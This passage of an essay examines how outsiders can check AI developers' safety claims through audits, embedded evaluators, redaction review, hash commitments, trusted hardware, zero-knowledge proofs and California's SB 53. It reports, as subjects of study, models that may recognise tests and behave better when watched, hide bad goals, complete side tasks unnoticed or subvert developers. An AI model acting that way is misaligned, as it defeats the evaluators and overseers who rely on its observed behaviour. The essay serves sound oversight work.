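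chance that a fault comes out = chance of seeing the evidence × chance of recognising the fault × chance of reporting it

An audit reveals a hidden fault only if the auditor sees the evidence, recognises the fault and reports it, which depend on access, competence and independence respectively. The chances of these three steps multiply, so high chances for two can't make up for a low chance for the third. For example, with invented numbers, if a reader puts the chance of a serious hidden fault at 30 percent, the auditor never raises a false alarm, and each step has a 90 percent chance, a clean opinion lowers the reader's estimate to 10 percent. If the chance of seeing the evidence is only 20 percent and the other two stay at 90, a clean opinion lowers the estimate only to 26 percent. The estimate is also 26 percent if the auditor has good access and competence but would report only 20 percent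 of the faults it recognised.

Readers need three more things from the rules an auditor works under. The standard must be public, so that readers can tell what the auditor was looking for. The auditor must publish the opinion even when it is unfavourable, or readers can't conclude anything when no opinion appears. And the auditor should face consequences for being wrong. American accountants who audit listed companies answer to an oversight board created after the Enron scandal, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body that could bar careless AI auditors from practising. The AI contracts they describe deal with confidentiality, so an auditor may have more to fear from leaking a secret than from missing a fault.

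### METR inside Anthropic

METR tested how much a reader gains from deep access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, as well as results from unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

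The card's figure lies inside METR's interval, so METR didn't prove it wrong. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) This is an example of the first abstraction error, and no outside reader, however careful, could have corrected it.

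METR's judgement mattered as well as its access. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because saving one person time doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. An auditor that only repeated the staff's estimates would have published a much higher number.

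Readers must take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Infobae also reports METR's warning that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

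Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. This is a serious reason, and METR in particular would find it hard to dismiss because it fears rapid progress. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

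He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Agreement between the two sides would be strong evidence if the finding embarrassed Anthropic. It is somewhat embarrassing, because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace during METR's visit. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

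Publishing the redacted evidence in full wouldn't have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. A second auditor with the same access might have reached a different number.

METR called its work an assessment, and it addressed speed more than compliance. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as giving her own view that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. An auditor hired to judge compliance would have had to address that question in its opinion.

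### Accenture inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Embedded evaluators can also watch models during training, follow decisions about release, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This is far more access than SecureBio had with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could be enough to satisfy almost anyone.

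The weak point is Accenture's independence from Anthropic. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. Accenture sells services that help companies use Claude, and the two firms have launched a cybersecurity product together. An Accenture evaluator who reported that Claude was unsafe would be criticising something that Accenture colleagues were selling.

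On the day Anthropic announced that it had picked Accenture for in-house safety evaluation, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and that accept no reward contingent on their findings. Accenture fails the second condition because it has other significant business with a frontier developer. It does better on a test of dependence used in other industries, which is whether one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. Even if Anthropic paid its whole share to Accenture in fees,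 that would be a small part of Accenture's revenue, which is tens of billions of dollars a year. But Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, which Arthur Andersen lacked at Enron.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a sales partnership with OpenAI a few days before announcing a similar one with Anthropic. Accenture therefore has little reason to favour one developer over the other, but it has a reason to want businesses to feel comfortable with both. It also has an interest in finding faults, because its clients will blame it if Claude damages their systems. Accenture could satisfy that interest by telling Anthropic about a fault privately, but readers need it to publish what it finds.

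Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly, though it says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run, as The Straits Times reports. It is unclear what the public will get to read. Anthropic says no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The agreement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

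Anthropic has since added an evaluator with fewer commercial ties. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on 15 October 2026, says that the company has begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR was expected to use its own funding. Anthropic also writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a developer they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

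Some auditors object to embedding evaluators in AI companies at all. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators with a badge and a desk go for drinks with the staff. They then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends, he said. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. An auditor can't question staff for months without getting to know them. Rotating evaluators would help, but some would leave just after learning where to look.

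### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI grants the access each assessment needs rather than access to everything an employee could see.

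OpenAI therefore still decides which questions the assessors ask. METR's first assessment concerns misaligned behaviour in the largest training run in which OpenAI has used reinforcement learning (training by reward). METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it will look for failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. Readers had no such information about the monitor behind OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol. A published miss rate would be useful, although a rate measured on a training run wouldn't necessarily apply to that comparison.

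Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. One of the claims it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

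Another term restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees, the source Chiodo thinks matters most. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that her team skipped a test and the records don't show it, readers will learn this only if OpenAI confirms it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Several refusals on one topic would give readers reason to be suspicious, but they still wouldn't learn what the engineer said.

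Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny, and he cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may make models safer without giving readers much reason to believe a system card.

### The White House accord and the laws

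According to NPR, the heads of six technology companies pledged in the September 2026 accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and each company presumably picks its own outsider and pays for the work, unless the outsider refuses payment, as METR does. Because the pledge allows either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could hire an evaluator to test one model and never show anyone its records. OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of keeping the pledge, so Apollo's redaction terms are a fair guide to what the public can expect to read under it.

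About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have said in an open letter that voluntary commitments without formal enforcement aren't enough. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports that they want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking and to keep a register of serious incidents.

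When NPR reported on the accord, it found no law requiring outside evaluation. Illinois SB 315 calls for annual audits starting in 2028, so it won't help anyone reading a card in 2026 or 2027. How much it helps after that will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and how much of their reports is public.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. The original version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Developers would have had a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier, and a mistaken certificate could have left an injured person worse off than no certificate. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct, which is closer to the missing condition of a penalty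 for bad work.

NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act as a recommendation. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice take on further duties, including giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but they find the evaluators themselves. They send the full report on a model to the EU's AI Office. The Code requires them to publish a version only where that helps to manage the risk, and a summary is enough. A European regulator may therefore have good grounds for believing a claim that readers still have to take on trust.

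### Methods, people and false assurance

Many critics doubt that auditors have adequate methods for evaluating AI systems. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as systems become more complex.

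Transluce's researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically, though the effects were small on average. An embedded evaluator, who tests a model from inside the company, may therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo's remedy is to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect an observer. Steinhardt replied that this won't reveal new problems before they happen.

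The objection is strong against auditors' opinions about how a model will behave, but much weaker against their opinions about what a company did. An auditor needs no new science to count the tests in a log, compare them with the card and ask who approved the release. So an audit could settle whether OpenAI reported all its tests of a model's autonomy, even though OpenAI has no definitive way to measure autonomy. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, also told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

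The shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome. Chiodo argues that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, because a team can't audit a job that none of its members understands. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one organisation's blind spots could affect what readers believe about two of the leading developers. Auditors are also short of time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

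Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for narrow parts of a job. A developer's recent employees could serve as specialists but not as leaders, and software could do some of the routine checking. Money seems less of an obstacle than the shortage of people to carry out audits, which more funding can't quickly fix. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, Anthropic's planned average of $200 million would pay for 40 of them.

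The last objection is that audits may make readers overconfident. The public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less, a difference financial auditors call the expectations gap. Auditors failed to prevent the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard, long after the reforms that followed Enron. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on aviation regulators who let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

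One proposal is to print the assurance level and its assumptions on every audit opinion, and to let the opinion lapse when the company changes the model, the safeguards or anything else the opinion depends on. This would protect careful readers but do less for people who see only the words "independently audited" in a launch post, since those words could describe three weeks of tests through an interface or three years of work inside the company.

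## Disclosure backed by proof, by a witness or by legal penalty

Readers of an audit have to trust the auditor about everything the auditor examined. A developer can also make single claims checkable through verified disclosure, which means publishing a claim along with a way to check it that doesn't rely on the developer's word. A witness may have read the parts the public can't see, or the developer may have committed to the contents of a document it will publish later. Special hardware or a mathematical proof can show that an answer came from a particular model. A law against false statements fits the definition only loosely, because it discourages the developer from lying without giving readers anything to check.

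### A witness to the redactions

Anthropic publishes risk reports alongside its system cards. The reports set out the company's full argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, with some passages blacked out. METR has reviewed these reports five times, starting in October 2025, and usually saw material that Anthropic kept from the public.

The first report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an internal critique of it, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the system card behind it.

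METR assessed how much the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were true, whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, accurately marked and justified on balance. The only ones that mattered to its assessment covered how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the figures but asked it to summarise them, and the final report describes what METR had seen. METR relied on this redacted information when it agreed that the low risk rating also applied to Opus 4.1, so readers have to trust METR on that point.

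The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted them all but corrected two of the explanations. Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and had cited public safety for another that also concerned its own security. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

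A reader can conclude from this that a named outsider read all five passages and found that they had little influence on its conclusions. That doesn't establish that Anthropic left nothing important out of the report, because METR didn't review whether the report should have included what Anthropic shared only in private messages. Readers know some of what Anthropic shared this way only because METR published it. Anthropic told METR that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. Anthropic also said that an automated scan for bad incentives in its training tasks had failed on 4 percent of them, though staff had made a basic check of the rest.

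METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections to Anthropic's argument: the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. It said it was more confident overall because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

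### The sixteenth answer

A survey of 16 Anthropic employees shows that a witness can add a lot but can also easily miss something. Anthropic used the survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

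The Opus 4.6 system card disclosed that three people had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and that Anthropic had then contacted all five. In its March review, METR wrongly wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one. The correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

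No outside reader could have found this error. METR had repeated it two months earlier, after reading the unredacted report and asking more than two dozen questions. The correction makes little difference to the evidence because the survey was already weak. The lowest estimate an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so all 15 people who answered negatively could have thought the probability was 40 percent. METR also objected that the survey's title and wording might encourage staff to give answers that made the model look less capable.

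METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. A reader who knows only that METR agreed with Anthropic will think more highly of the risk report than METR does.

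### Who can stop the witness from speaking

Anthropic had some control over what METR published. The terms of the four reviews from 2026 differ:

| Review | What METR had | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, written answers | Redact the review or veto it | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| 8 May | Unpublished supplement, including the survey questions | Redact or veto | No redactions |
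| 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Redact or veto | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | METR describes all redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

If a company can veto a review, published praise is less informative, because readers may see only the reviews the company was willing to have published. Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports while it was still working on the March and May reviews. If Anthropic had then vetoed one, people could have asked why it wasn't published.

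Companies in another METR project could withdraw more easily. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participant could leave silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. The report says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A reader can't tell from such a report whether another company joined, disliked the draft and left.

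The October review was much more limited than the November one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but not whether the records behind it were accurate.

The November review came out of METR's long stay at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models covered, those of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company might want to veto such a finding, so its publication is a better sign of METR's freedom than any of the contract terms.

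The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's own model, so whatever the review's merits, a reader who distrusts Anthropic has no reason to count it as a second opinion.

### Committing to a document before publishing it

A developer can prove that it wrote something by a certain date without letting anyone read it yet. It does this with a hash, the short code that trackers such as ConductAtlas use to detect changes in a document. A good hash has two useful properties: nobody can work backwards from the code to the document, and nobody can find a second document with the same code. The procedure is simple:

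1. The developer writes the document and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of the two together and publishes only the hash.
3. Later, it publishes the document and the random number.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches, the developer has not changed a character.

The random number prevents guessing. If the hash covered only a whole-number percentage, a reader could hash all 101 possibilities in less than a second and see which one matched.

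Anthropic does this with software flaws found by its models, including an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reported Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of bugs, 99 percent of them not yet fixed. Anthropic couldn't publish the details to prove its claim without showing attackers which bugs they could exploit.

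Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 hashes on its vulnerability dashboard as of 2 November. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the finding's status and severity after telling the software's maintainers, then the project's name and the type of flaw after the agreed period of secrecy ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the list, marked as withdrawn, so the company can't remove its mistakes unnoticed as long as somebody keeps old copies of the list.

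The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic says the dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A distrustful reader should therefore rely instead on the earliest copy of the page that someone else saved.

A hash also can't show that a flaw is real, since anyone can commit to a description of a bug that doesn't exist. Tom's Hardware called the launch of Mythos a sales pitch, and objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. That objection is much weaker now, because by November outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. However, Anthropic engaged those firms, and it sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the same check, so some of those may be false. The 629 flaws that maintainers have fixed are better evidence,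 because the maintainers were convinced enough to change their own software.

The ledger also doesn't show everything Anthropic's models reported. The models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, but the ledger covers only those that Anthropic has disclosed or plans to disclose. Anthropic chose which findings to commit to, and the hashes provide no evidence about the rest.

System cards could use the same method where selective disclosure does most harm. Before testing a model, a developer could publish the hash of a file that lists every planned test, the settings, the number of attempts and the results that would stop a release, then publish the file itself with the card. Competitors would learn nothing from the hash before the card came out. Without having to trust the developer, readers with a dated copy of the hash could check that the developer hadn't rewritten the list afterwards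 and compare the thresholds in the file with the release decision.

But a developer could run ten tests in private, pick the three that the model passed, commit to a plan containing only those three, and run them again. The hash would still match, because it proves only that the developer wrote the plan before publishing the results, not before knowing them.

### Tying an answer to a model

A hash can also identify a model. The weights are a file, so a developer can publish their hash in the card without revealing them. The hash identifies the model more precisely than a name such as "Claude Opus 5" or "GPT-6 Astra", because a company can put a new snapshot behind the same name. Open-source developers already use hashes in a similar way. If a program has a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source code and check that the result has the same hash as the distributed version.

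The hash alone doesn't connect the weights to any test result, but a trusted execution environment can. This is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. The chip computes hashes of the program, the weights and the test questions as they are loaded. After the run, it signs a statement that ties those hashes to the hash of the complete transcript. It signs with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

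A sealed computing environment would help when both sides have secrets to protect. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to send its private questions to Anthropic's servers for a verified test of Fable 5, and Anthropic wasn't going to send the foundation its weights. If both loaded their secrets into the same sealed environment, the foundation could get a score without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Each would first have to inspect the program that runs inside, because a program that leaks the questions would do so even on a sealed chip.

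Readers would no longer have to trust the developer about what ran, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspects the program. Researchers have broken several designs of this kind, some by tampering with the hardware, and a developer that runs the test in its own building has physical access to the chip. A test in a data centre that neither party controls would be more convincing.

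A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It lets a developer prove that weights with a published hash gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, without revealing anything else about the weights. The developer turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations, commits to every intermediate value, and then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any value were wrong.

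The reason a few random checks can cover so many equations is a fact about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If a checker picks one point at random from *p* possibilities, a false calculation that has been written as a polynomial will pass with a probability of at most

*d* / *p*.

With *d* at one million and *p* at about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, the probability is less than one in two trillion. The checker doesn't have to repeat the model's work.

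Producing the proof takes the developer far more computing than producing the answer. That is tolerable for a few short answers but a serious obstacle for an evaluation like OpenAI's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks. The tool simulator and the monitor in that comparison were also language models and would need their own proofs. The mathematics also requires exact whole-number arithmetic, while models normally run on rounded decimals, so the developer may have to prove the answers of a slightly altered copy of the model. Trusted hardware can run the unaltered model much closer to its normal speed, which makes it the more practical choice for a whole system card.

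A developer could combine these methods by publishing a hash of every released snapshot, running the card's tests in sealed hardware that records the full transcripts, and depositing the weights with a third party. The third party would publish the weights once a preset condition was met, such as freely available models becoming at least as capable in every dangerous area. Anyone could then check the weights against the hash and rerun the tests. To make exact repeats possible, the developer would also have to fix the sources of randomness, since the same model usually gives different answers to the same prompt.

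Publishing the deposited weights would let outsiders verify far more than the published scores do, because they would have white-box access and could run any test the developer had left out. But they might have to wait years, until long after the release decision. Someone would also have to decide whether the condition for publication had been met, and if the model turned out to be more dangerous than people thought, nobody could take the weights back.

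### A penalty for false statements

California's SB 53 lets developers make claims in their own words but allows the state to punish some false ones. Developers may include the information the law requires about a new model in its system card, in which case the law applies directly to that part of the card.

The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so the ban usually wouldn't cover a false hallucination rate. The law also exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which would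 probably excuse an honest miscount like the one in Anthropic's survey.

A legal ban on misleading statements could matter more to readers than a ban on false ones. If a developer published three passes and concealed seven failures on a test of biological weapons knowledge, the published results would be true and would pass a check by hash or zero-knowledge proof. A court could still find the card misleading. California's attorney general would first have to learn about the missing tests and then prove the case, and no ruling yet shows how broadly "misleading" applies.

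The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic plans to spend on embedded evaluation every two days. A developer that saw a 10 percent chance of paying the maximum would face an expected fine of $100,000, which is trivial next to the income from a leading model. Bad publicity would probably worry it more, and investors might too. Anthropic has filed for a public share offering, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. American securities law lets shareholders sue over material misstatements in such a filing, so readers can rely more on a safety claim that a company repeats there than on the same claim in a system card.

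SB 53 also lets a developer redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The public still can't read the missing passages, but an investigator might later compare the two versions, so inventing a reason for a redaction is risky.

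*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 authors led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind the law. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. The report came out in November 2026, a year after the law passed, and describes much of the verification work as unfinished. Officials still have to decide how detailed a safety framework must be and how to sort incident reports. The report says California also needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

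Ziosi and her co-authors disclose that one of them now works for Anthropic and another for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, and that a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These ties give little reason to doubt the report's description of the law, because readers can compare it with the statute.

California's law may not last in its present form. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that, according to thezvi, would have overridden much state law. If Congress passed a similar bill, the value of California's penalties would depend on what replaced them.

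### Employees who know what the card left out

A fine deters false statements only if someone discovers them, and the developer's employees are the most likely to know. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

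This partly makes up for the limits on what Apollo Research can publish from its conversations with OpenAI's staff. An engineer whose team skipped a test could tell the attorney general instead. But an engineer who doesn't work on safety may lack the law's protection, and the attorney general doesn't have to tell the public anything.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the Astra system card, resigned from OpenAI in the autumn and went public with his concerns. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that the companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that the problem lies in their culture as much as in specific rules. Few people could be better placed to judge how OpenAI prepared the card, so his view is a good reason to read it more sceptically. But readers can't tell from a judgement about a company's culture which sentence in the card to doubt.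 If a whistleblower said "we ran this test four times and published the last result", an investigator would know what to look for.

### A perfect proof of a 99 percent refusal rate

Suppose a card says that a model refused 99 percent of harmful requests. The developer used 1,000 prompts and counted 990 refusals. It publishes a valid proof that the model with a certain hash gave these answers to these prompts. The proof establishes beyond reasonable dispute that the run took place as described, but it leaves four things unproven.

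The first is that the prompts were representative. Suppose the model refused all of 900 blunt requests and 90 of 100 that were disguised as something innocent, for a total of 990 out of 1,000. If real users disguise half of their harmful requests, the model will refuse only 95 percent of harmful requests overall, and five times as many will succeed as the card implies. More mathematics can't show whether the prompts were representative, because that depends on what real users ask.

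The developer may also have tried several prompt sets or snapshots and reported only the best result. The proof wouldn't reveal this, and sealed hardware can't record runs on another machine. The best defence is for the developer to commit to the weights first and for an outsider then to draw the prompts at random from a large collection, so that earlier runs can't guide the choice of prompts. Ten failures in 1,000 random prompts would put the failure rate for the whole collection between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The outsider still has to choose the collection, so it remains uncertain whether that rate applies to real users.

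The grader may also be wrong. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then supplied information that helped with it. If 50 of the 990 answers counted as refusals did this, the true refusal rate would be 94 percent. The developer could prove that its grading program gave these grades, but not that the grades were correct. Publishing the answers would let readers regrade them, but the most important ones are too dangerous to publish. A witness such as METR could read a sample of them and report how often the grader was wrong.

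Finally, customers may be using a different model from the one the developer tested, which is the one the hash in the card identifies. Statistical methods for spotting a substitute work poorly when outsiders don't have the weights. The developer could run its public service in trusted hardware too and attach a signed hash to every answer, but the hash would have to cover the filters and standing instructions as well as the weights. In June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights, so a customer could not have used a matching hash of the weights to tell which requests the product would refuse.
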